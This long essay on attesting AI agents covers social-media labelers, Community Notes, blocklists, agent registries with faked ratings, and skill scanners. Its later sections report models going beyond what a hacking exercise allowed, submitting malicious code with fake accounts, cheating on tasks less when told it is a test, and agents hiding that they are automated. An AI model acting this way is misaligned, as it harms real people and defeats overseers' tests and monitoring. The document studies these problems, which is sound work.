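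According to *AT-Proto Label Services* (quilling.dev), appeals against an outside labeler appear to go to the labeler itself, if it accepts reports at all. The attestor then judges its own work. Someone who loses an appeal can complain publicly and hope subscribers leave, but cannot appeal to a higher body.

Even an accurate label can be unwelcome. Willison describes the Private School Labeller, which marks people who went to private schools. Some of them objected, and someone asked about pupils on scholarships. The labeler's creator replied that scholarship pupils still counted, because the label was meant to show who had the advantages that follow from a private education. Willison compares the service to a separate web page about Bluesky profiles, since only subscribers see the labels. That defense would be much weaker if an app turned the labeler on by default.

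### Who pays for independent labeling

Bluesky set aside $10,000 to help outside labelers, enough for 20 grants of $500 (*Labeling Services Microgrants*, 2024). Each recipient could also request $5,000 of credit for Amazon's cloud services. Bluesky had stopped taking applications by 2025. A $500 grant might cover a small server, but it would buy very little of a moderator's time.

bnewbold.net expects labelers to be harder to sustain than any other part of the network, both financially and in human terms, and wants commercial apps to support them. That would be a form of relying-party payment, though an app could still put pressure on a labeler that flagged its advertisers.

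Volunteer services can also depend on a few people getting along. Aegis, which served LGBTQIA+ and other marginalized users, was one of the first three grant recipients. It "blew up after a personal dispute", according to McArthur (2025), a developer who spoke at an AT Protocol conference. McArthur's alternative lets people propose labels and vote on them, and each labeler decides how much agreement to require. This reduces the dependence on a few volunteers, but anyone who can create many accounts could swing the vote.

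McArthur had also spent a week trying to get Bluesky to notice a new labeler. According to quilling.dev, Bluesky limits each outside labeler to 5 labels a second, 5,000 an hour and 50,000 a day, but exempts its own. Bluesky doesn't tell operators when it rejects their labels, so they may not realize that their warnings aren't reaching anyone.

The quota of 50,000 labels a day leaves plenty of room for flagging bad accounts but would seriously hinder certifying good ones. At that rate, covering 41.4 million accounts once would take more than two years. If favorable labels expired after three months, a labeler could keep only about 4.6 million accounts certified at any time.

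### Labelers for automated accounts

Several labelers try to identify bots and AI agents. According to Astral100, Skywatch Blue looks for inauthentic behavior and labels some accounts "Fully Automated Luxury Reply Guy". Hailey's Moderation labels AI agents that volunteer for it, after a manual check. A third service, aimod.social, shut down because of false alarms, and Blacksky Moderation added its own AI labeler to fill the gap.

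Agents can also label themselves, but Bluesky's app doesn't display those labels unless a labeler repeats them. Under another proposal, a labeler would send a private message to an agent's stated operator and issue a "verified-operator" label if the operator replies. The label would show that somebody answers messages about the agent, but not how the agent behaves.

Astral100 (Astral), which wrote these essays about governing AI agents, calls itself an autonomous research agent and names the account jj.bsky.social as its operator. Astral would benefit from its own main proposal, which is to reward agents that openly declare what they are, as Astral does.

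*The Labeler as Mechanism Design* (Astral, 2026) treats disclosure as a game between agents and a labeler. An agent that discloses it is automated loses a little reach, because some users filter out bots. An agent that hides this operates freely unless the labeler catches it, and even then it only receives an advisory label that lasts seven days and restricts nothing. Astral concludes that sophisticated agents do better by hiding.

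The analysis gives no numbers for these payoffs, so this example uses invented ones. An agent loses 1 point by disclosing, gains 2 by hiding successfully and loses 3 if caught. If *d* is the chance of detection, hiding yields 2(1 − *d*) − 3*d* points on average, so the agent does better by hiding than by disclosing whenever *d* is below 60%.

| Type of agent | Astral's detection rate | Average payoff from hiding | Payoff from disclosing |
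|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that posts on a schedule | 90% or more | −2.5 or worse | −1 |
| Account that farms attention | 70% | −1.5 | −1 |
| Conversational agent | "maybe 10%" | +1.5 | −1 |

The detection rates are Astral's guesses, and it offers no data for them. But the conclusion about conversational agents would hold even if the guesses were far off, because in this example the detection rate for these agents would have to reach 60% before disclosure became worthwhile.

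A labeler could instead make the penalty harsher. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty would have to rise from 3 points to 28, and people whom the labeler mistook for bots would suffer it too. Astral therefore prefers to reward disclosure. In the example, any reward worth more than 2.5 points would be enough.

Every agent that disclosed would get such a reward, including a spammer that admitted to being a bot. The reward would also have to come from someone able to provide it, such as an app that gave declared agents more visibility. Astral has little evidence that such incentives work. It cites a study by Calin (2026) of 626 agents on a network where each agent must choose which others to trust. The agents formed clusters far more often than chance would predict, but this doesn't show that they were honest.

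### Community Notes and agreement between opponents

In the Community Notes program on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. X publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that the core of the system is matrix factorization, a technique that infers people's leanings from their past ratings. In simplified form, the software assumes that

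rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, then publishes notes whose helpfulness is high enough. The last term accounts for any support a note gets because it favors the rater's own side, so that support doesn't count toward the note's helpfulness.

Suppose 90 people on the left rate a note helpful and 10 people on the right rate it unhelpful. Its raw approval is 90%, but since the two sides disagree completely, we would expect a neutral rater to approve it about half the time. A second note that 80% of each side finds helpful has lower raw approval but scores higher on helpfulness. A crowd of fake accounts that all act like one side therefore gains much less than it would in a simple vote.

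Fewer posts get notes, and the notes appear later, because each note has to wait until enough people on both sides have rated it. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that publishes some notes with fewer ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). *Needs More Ratings* proposes going further and publishing a note once the evidence for it matches what the system accepted for earlier notes.

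*Needs More Ratings* cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, working together, kept helpful notes from appearing. It also cites work showing that well-placed accounts can fake agreement between opponents. Blocking a note is probably the easier attack, because requiring support from both sides gives each side nearly a veto.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds that the filter meant to exclude unreliable raters can fail. X might detect an attack from a sudden drop in published notes about one group, but it would need to know which notes concern that group, and the algorithm's estimates of a note's leaning can be inaccurate. These results may overstate the danger in practice, because *Gaming Consensus* analyzes only the core algorithm, X and Meta add other defenses, and faking agreement requires a good understanding of how people on the platform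 rate.

For AI agents, the main divide might be between operators and website owners. A rule like this would work well for claims that both sides accept once they see the logs. But raters could split the way OpenAI and publishers do over the claim that ChatGPT-User wrongly ignored robots.txt, and if they did, the warning would never appear, even if the logs were accurate.

### Shared blocklists on Mastodon

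Mastodon consists of many independently run servers, and each server's administrator can cut off contact with other servers. Administrators often share lists of servers to block. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) finds that even widely used lists often omit details such as which servers' blocks they rely on. The decision process behind one list, IFTAS-DNI, is undisclosed, and another, Garden Fence, draws partly on lists that aren't public.

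The operators of a blocked server can hardly contest the decision without knowing who made it or why. Some lists rely on consensus. One counts how many of 27 other blocklists include a server, but this count is misleading if those lists copy one another.

Administrators can also use tools such as FediCheck and FediBlockHole to adopt a trusted list's blocks quickly. These tools spread mistakes as fast as they spread warnings about abusive servers. Each administrator can ignore the list, but that does little to help a wrongly listed server if most of them never review the entries.

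### Government pressure on labelers and raters

In *'Composable Moderation' May Protect Bluesky from Political Pressure*, Hingle (2025) argues that having many moderation services leaves politicians with no central moderator to pressure. If one service gives in, others can keep enforcing their own standards. But Hingle acknowledges that, for now, Bluesky is fully responsible for moderation across the network.

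Bluesky already runs labelers to comply with demands from national authorities, and users who connect from those countries can't change the labelers' settings. Singh and colleagues found that the labeler for Turkey had issued 31 labels, all of which hid posts or accounts. The hidden posts they examined criticized or mocked the Turkish government. Outsiders could discover this because the labels were public, but the posts stayed hidden from readers in Turkey who used Bluesky's app.

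NewsGuard's case shows how officials can pressure an independent rater through its customers. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and is paid by the consumers and advertisers who rely on its ratings. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chairman, accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical.

In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications. The company handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, accusing the agency of using its powers "to attack and punish a private news organization"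 (NewsGuard, 2026). The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation.

In April the FTC reached a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, that bars them from steering clients' money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records. A judge refused to block the agency's actions, saying that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the company had suffered.

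The FTC could threaten NewsGuard's income without changing any of its ratings, because a few advertising groups buy on behalf of many clients. An attestor that sold its findings to a handful of gatekeepers would be exposed in the same way, even if no operator could influence it. Boycotts are also a legitimate concern, because if every major buyer relies on the same rater, a mistaken rating can cut a site off from almost all of them. Under the settlement, individual advertisers may still ask for NewsGuard's ratings, but NewsGuard has to persuade them one at a time.

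## Open registries and scanners for AI agents and software

A public blockchain is harder to pressure than a company like NewsGuard, because many computers keep copies of it, anyone can add a record, and nobody can delete one. In January 2026, developers launched registries for AI agents on several blockchains under a draft standard called ERC-8004.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a public identifier, and the Reputation Registry collects feedback about it. The Validation Registry records checks by independent validators, who might repeat a job to see whether the agent did it properly.

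### How the registry records feedback

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and feedback record on three blockchains from launch to May 13, 2026. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service.

To leave feedback, a reviewer sends a transaction containing the agent's number, a score and up to two tags for what the score measures, such as "uptime". The reviewer can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. Anyone can reply to feedback, and reviewers can revoke their own, which stays visible but is marked as revoked. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, but an owner can get around this by opening a second blockchain account, or wallet.

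The standard sets no scale for the scores. Under the tag "review", some people rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while more than 700 records on Base use the score field for revenue in dollars.

The registry has no official overall score. A relying party chooses which reviewers to include and gets the mean of their scores. Because a score can be almost any number, an agent's operator can inflate this mean with a single rating, and a rival can lower it just as easily. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the mean to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

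Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of perfect scores would still raise their average to 90. An agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 perfect scores to reach 90, so an agent with two ratings averaging 80 needs two more. The median agent below 90 needed only one, and the reviewer pays only the transaction fee.

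| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

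### How reliable the Sybil test is

A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send it money before it can pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to the one that first funded that wallet, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same wallet, even if the reviewers used different blockchains.

People can share a funder without coordinating. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange often receive their first coins from the exchange's own wallet, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its new users. The researchers give no error rate for the test and describe the groups it finds as possibly coordinated.

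The test can also miss real coordination, because it ignores wallets whose first money came from a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. On Base, one operator used such a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The true share of Sybil reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows.

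Even without the test, there are good reasons to distrust the feedback. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers wrote about three-quarters of all records, far too few to rely on even if they were all independent. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never paid by the method agents there use to charge customers.

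Much of the flagged feedback doesn't look like bought praise. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged records raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Scripts that automatically rate many agents could explain this better than operators promoting their own agents.

Ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents there that offered a service. Where other feedback existed for comparison, the flagged reviews typically raised an agent's score by about 16 points. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that more active agents on Ethereum tend to have higher adjusted reputations. Those agents may deserve their reputations, but promotion could also explain the pattern, since active agents are the ones most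 worth promoting.

The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by trusting a false score. There was little money to lose. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received only $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of a fake record.

The registries kept growing after May. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated to September 1, 2026) counted 505,567 feedback records from 21,872 addresses. A single address had written all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain. The number of registered agents is also a poor guide to how much people use the feedback system. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), BNB Smart Chain had 62% of registered identities but only 2% of feedback, while Base had about 11% of identities and 79% of feedback.

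### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- **Separate live agents from placeholders.** Every directory would apply the same test and hide agents that fail it.
- **Define the scores.** Each tag would have a unit and a permitted range, and one tag would serve as the overall rating.
- **Use a more robust average.** The registry would use a median or drop extreme scores, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
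- **Require evidence of a transaction.** Each record would refer to a payment or task that others could verify.
- **Make influence expensive.** Reviewers might put down a deposit that they could lose in a dispute, or have more influence if they had paid the agent more.
- **Limit each funder's influence.** Wallets that shared a funder would count together, and the ban on rating one's own agent would cover all of them.

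The first two would make the records easier to use but not more trustworthy. A median protects a score only if fewer than half the ratings are corrupt, so it would help little on Base if the flagged records there are fake.

Requiring payments would help more, but an operator can pay its own agent and lose only the fees. Somebody already seems to have moved money this way, though the motive is unclear. Shen and colleagues found that on December 4, 2025, a payment of $9,997 passed from wallet to wallet, halving at each step. At least 42% of that day's $103,687 in recorded payments was the same money counted again. If reviewers gained influence by spending more, an operator could buy influence cheaply by repeatedly sending the same money between its own wallets.

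Limiting each funder would stop the laziest attackers, but it would also reduce the influence of honest strangers who used the same exchange. A more careful attacker could fund wallets from several exchanges. The researchers haven't tested any of the six repairs.

### The missing validators

These measurements all cover customer feedback, which is weaker evidence than a report from an independent attestor with a testing method and a reputation to protect. ERC-8004's Validation Registry was meant for such reports, but when Xiong and colleagues collected their data, it had no confirmed deployment on a main network, where real money changes hands. The study therefore can't show how well a market of professional attestors would work.

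That doesn't appear to have changed. In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the Validation Registry as available only on test networks while a working group finished the part that uses secure hardware. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had brought ERC-8004 to its own blockchain, but listed only the identity and reputation registries. Shen and colleagues, whose data run up to September 1, also measured only those two because they were the ones with activity.

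### Attestation protocols proposed in 2026

Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes a network of independent scanners that continually score agents' behavior. A scanner can't belong to the operator of an agent it measures, and it has to publish its method. It rates text from the agent on three measures, including how much the agent's behavior has drifted, and signs the result. Relying parties calculate their own trust scores from these results.

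Trust declines quickly without new scans. At the default rate, a perfect score of 1 falls below 0.7, the minimum for full trust, in about six minutes. This reduces the danger from old attestations, a problem when OpenAI changed ChatGPT-User's policy on robots.txt. But the agent submits the text for scanning, so it could send harmless samples while misbehaving elsewhere.

The scanners also check one another. Every five minutes, one of them sends the others a test input, and the network excludes any scanner whose scores differ from the majority's by more than 0.05, until somebody reviews it. This would catch a broken scanner, but it would also exclude one that detected something the others had missed. Like paying attestors to agree, this makes scanners more likely to share the same mistakes.

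Pelto calls the result "a risk indicator, not a verdict" and warns against using uncalibrated scores as the only reason to shut an agent out. The draft, which was due to expire on October 6, 2026, reports no users.

Under ERC-8273, a proposal on Ethereum's standards site, an attestation is valid for a much shorter time. The attestor checks an agent privately, then approves and triggers its action in a single blockchain transaction. The approval expires when the transaction ends, leaving only a record for later audits. For example, if an attestor approved a trade of up to $1,000 and somebody changed the amount to $100,000, the receiving program would reject the trade.

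This prevents an operator from earning an attestation with one agent and using it for another, but it grants permission for a single action and doesn't report on past conduct. The proposal also leaves others to decide which attestors deserve trust. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* would add standard checks of an agent's security and its wallet's history. None of the measurement studies above counts attestations made under these three proposals.

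### Limiting losses instead of judging agents

*AgentValve* proposes a way for agents to trade safely even if they can't tell which reviews are fake. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts others, and a payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along a chain of agents from buyer to seller.

Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest seller with $10. The seller can create a thousand fake agents that trust it with $1,000 each, but every chain of trust from an honest buyer to the seller still has to pass through one of the two $10 limits, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk. Each payment temporarily uses up some of the trust along its chain. A good or neutral review restores that trust, and a bad review removes it permanently.

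A dishonest buyer could use up the trust between honest agents by leaving false complaints, but it would first have to pay honest sellers and get trust in return. If chains can have at most *H* links, the buyer can destroy at most *H* − 1 times what it has paid. With a limit of four links, a buyer that has paid $100 could destroy up to $300 of trust.

The system needs gatekeepers because it starts from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest. It is also only a prototype, tested on Ethereum data and simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. Fees for a common payment would be about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices. Shen and colleagues found that the median payment in one system for agents on Base was $0.0012. Even if fees on Base were a twentieth as high, as they are for leaving feedback, they would exceed most of those payments, so the check would make sense only for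 larger purchases.

### What happened when antivirus companies pooled their labels

Antivirus companies have published competing labels about software for much longer. Since 2004, anyone has been able to upload a file to VirusTotal, a website now owned by Google, and see which of several dozen antivirus engines flag it as malicious. The companies that run the engines can see one another's verdicts too.

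Around the end of 2009, the antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether its competitors were copying. It created 20 harmless files, labeled ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging those ten files, which careful analysis would have shown to be harmless.

Copying also lets companies sabotage each other. In 2015, two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files, which the rivals' products could then delete or disable on customers' computers. Kaspersky denied it.

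In 2016 VirusTotal stopped sharing results with companies that didn't contribute their own scanners to the public site. That made free-riding harder, but a company that contributed a scanner could still copy other scanners' results.

Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, recorded the verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 files every day for a year. Engines often changed their verdicts, and many changes reversed soon afterward. Some groups of engines gave such similar verdicts that the researchers advised against counting them as independent. These engines may copy one another, or they may share technology, since several companies license the same engine from Bitdefender.

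In the study, requiring several engines to agree made the overall label more stable, provided the required number was sensible. Picking a few supposedly trustworthy engines didn't always work well.

### A lawsuit over an unfavorable label

Antivirus companies also label one another's products. In October 2016, Malwarebytes broadened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" and began blocking SpyHunter, a security program from its competitor Enigma Software. Enigma sued, accusing Malwarebytes of using the label to hurt a rival.

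Malwarebytes relied on Section 230, a US law that protects companies that filter material they consider objectionable. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that this protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it ruled that a security company's description of a competitor's product as "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim that a court can test. The court didn't decide in either ruling whether SpyHunter deserved its labels.

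The 2019 ruling matters most for attestors that sell agents of their own or compete with the operators they judge. The 2023 ruling is a problem for behavioral attestations more generally. A claim like "This agent ignored robots.txt on March 2" is specific enough for an operator to dispute, which also makes it easier to sue over than a vague opinion. An attestor that kept good evidence would have a strong defense, but a volunteer who couldn't afford years in court might withdraw an accurate label.

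### Scanners for agent add-ons

The newest market for software labels is for skills, add-ons that give an AI agent instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a particular task. A malicious skill could contain instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger, so skill directories publish reports from several security scanners. These scanners mostly examine a skill's contents, so even a correct report doesn't show what an agent will do with the skill.

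*Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from one directory, skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them as malicious, but 6,032 of those had only one flag. How many skills a directory blocked would depend enormously on how many scanners it required to agree:

| Scanners that must flag a skill | Skills blocked | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,402 | 31% |
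| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

On average, each scanner flagged about 9% of the skills. If their choices had been unrelated, we would expect all five to agree on less than one skill, but they agreed on 33. Those skills may have been obviously malicious, or the scanners may have used similar rules.

Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, translated four scanners' reports on 386 skills into a common set of risks. Even then, only one scanner had reported the risk in 79.9% of the skill-risk combinations. The figure was 82.4% for three scanners run on 317 skills that a benchmark had labeled malicious, so low agreement isn't limited to harmless or borderline cases.

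One skill in the study creates voice messages and includes an access token, which works like a password, in a command. Snyk's scanner rated this a serious risk and advised blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported only that the skill lacked warnings for users, and passed it. Two other scanners passed it without reporting any problem with the token. These four overall verdicts give a directory little basis for deciding whether to list the skill. A report that identified the exact command and the risk would let the directory make its own assessment.

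*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) published the outputs of three scanners alongside the verdicts of ClawHub, the skill directory for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Comparing the two doesn't settle which is right, because ClawHub uses scanner results when it reviews skills, so its verdicts aren't an independent check.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the verdicts of ClawHub's three scanners with human judgments. The scanners, including VirusTotal, disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Two security specialists then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, discussed their disagreements and decided that 69 needed human attention. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the least sensitive scanner caught 22% of such skills and the most sensitive caught 61%.

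Those estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an earlier archive, so the rates for all of ClawHub may differ. The specialists also flagged privacy and financial concerns that fell short of malice, and it may be reasonable for a malware scanner not to report these. Still, a user who took a pass from any one scanner to mean that a skill was safe would often be wrong.

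Users had done little to fill the gap. About 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, although 85% of those with readable files contained text associated with sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using passwords.

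## Tests of how well outsiders can measure an agent's behavior

A scanner can read a skill's files, but an attestor vouching for an agent has to predict what the agent will do, usually by watching it carry out tasks. Even an honest, well-paid attestor may not be able to watch enough of them.

### How many clean tests a pass requires

An attestor can establish that an agent did something from a single observation, but needs many tests to show that it doesn't do something, and even those only give an upper bound on how often it does.

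Suppose an agent breaks a rule at random in a share *p* of its tasks. The chance that it passes *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean tests.

| Clean tests | Failure rate they rule out | Chance that an agent failing once in 1,000 tasks passes them all |
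|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 97% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |

Such low rates can matter. An agent that handles a million tasks a day and breaks the rule in one of every 10,000 would break it 100 times a day.

Real tests are often much smaller. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models 122 times in total on simulated hacking exercises. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), two of the models took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond what the exercise allowed. The other five took none, but they had only 44 runs among them, an average of about nine each. A model that misbehaves in as many as 28% of runs could plausibly have nine clean runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos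 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and its true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%.

Repeating the same test many times doesn't reveal misbehavior that occurs only in untested situations. Suppose an agent always misbehaves in 1% of situations and never in the rest. An attestor that tries 100 random situations has a 37% chance of missing all the bad ones, whether it runs each situation once or 300 times.

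Competing attestors could share the work. Five attestors that each ran 6,000 tests without a failure would together support the same upper limit on the agent's failure rate as one that ran 30,000, provided they tested the same version on comparable tasks and published every failure. They would also have to publish how many tests they ran, because relying parties couldn't combine the results if they knew only that the agent had passed.

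### Why an attestation expires

Those 30,000 tests would describe one model with one set of instructions and tools. If the operator changes any of these, the results no longer describe the agent that is running. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. A fixed expiry date is a cruder safeguard, because an operator can change an agent the day after the test.

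Attestors can't easily tell in advance which changes to an agent will affect its behavior. With the same model, an agent may obey robots.txt when it uses one web-browsing tool and ignore it when it uses another that never reads the file. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite an estimate that 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. About two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

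Retesting everything after each change would be expensive. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents a test, 30,000 tests cost $3,000, so an agent that changed every week would cost about $156,000 a year to test. Running a few hundred tests after each change would cost far less and would reveal a large deterioration, though not a small one.

An operator may not know that its agent has changed, because many operators rent their models from other companies. The test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed in *Model Equality Testing* sends the same prompts to a rented model and a trusted copy, then compares the answers. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the provider is running something different. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across the alterations they tried. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering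 Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those of the versions Meta had released. Providers often compress models to save money, so a mismatch needn't mean fraud.

Outsiders can't get a trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude, so an attestor could instead save an agent's answers on the day of the test and compare later answers with them. This might show that something had changed, but not what. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) find in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that checks based only on text are weak against subtle changes. They discuss secure hardware that can prove which model is running. This hardware would let an attestation lapse as soon as the model changed, but the provider would have to install it.

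### Suspecting a test and behaving differently

AI models can learn to recognize tests without anybody intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers programmed to recognize emissions tests. When AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

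The 96% figure doesn't measure how inaccurate the test results were. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and its suspicion distorts a result only if the model acts on it.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

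A more direct method is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) does this with a task that tempted models to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. An attestor who ran only the labeled version would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and most tests aren't labeled so plainly. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws.

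A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also accompany worse behavior. In AISI's July exercises, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

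Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. An attestor should be more cautious about a passed test than a failed one, since the agent may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

Newer models misbehaved far less in these simulations, but the two organizations that investigated disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized that they were being tested. An ordinary attestor, with less access and expertise, would find it even harder to determine the cause.

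### Watching agents in real use

Observing agents at work avoids much of this problem, because the tasks are real and may far outnumber those an attestor could stage. A website that receives thousands of requests from a crawler can measure the crawler's compliance with robots.txt better than a ten-question test could.

An observer can't choose the situations an agent faces. A shopping agent may behave well for months because no seller has offered it a kickback, and if it then accepts one, the observer finds out only after a real customer has been harmed. The observer may also see only part of what happened. A website's logs record which pages a crawler fetched, but not what its operator did with those pages. The operator usually has the fullest records, which may contain customers' private data.

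Attestors can learn most by comparing an agent's behavior in tests with its behavior in real tasks. If an agent cheated in 7% of tests and 34% of similar real tasks, 40 cases of each would usually be enough to reveal the difference. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.5%, the attestor would need about 3,000 of each. In both cases, the attestor would also have to recognize cheating equally well in tests and in records of real tasks.

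Observation may also become less reliable. Developers often monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several companies' safety claims from the inside. Its work shows what skilled outsiders can achieve with different levels of access.

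In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company hadn't intended. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

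The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An attestor working from the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", solely on that internal report. They could judge Anthropic's reasoning much better than they could check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

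METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

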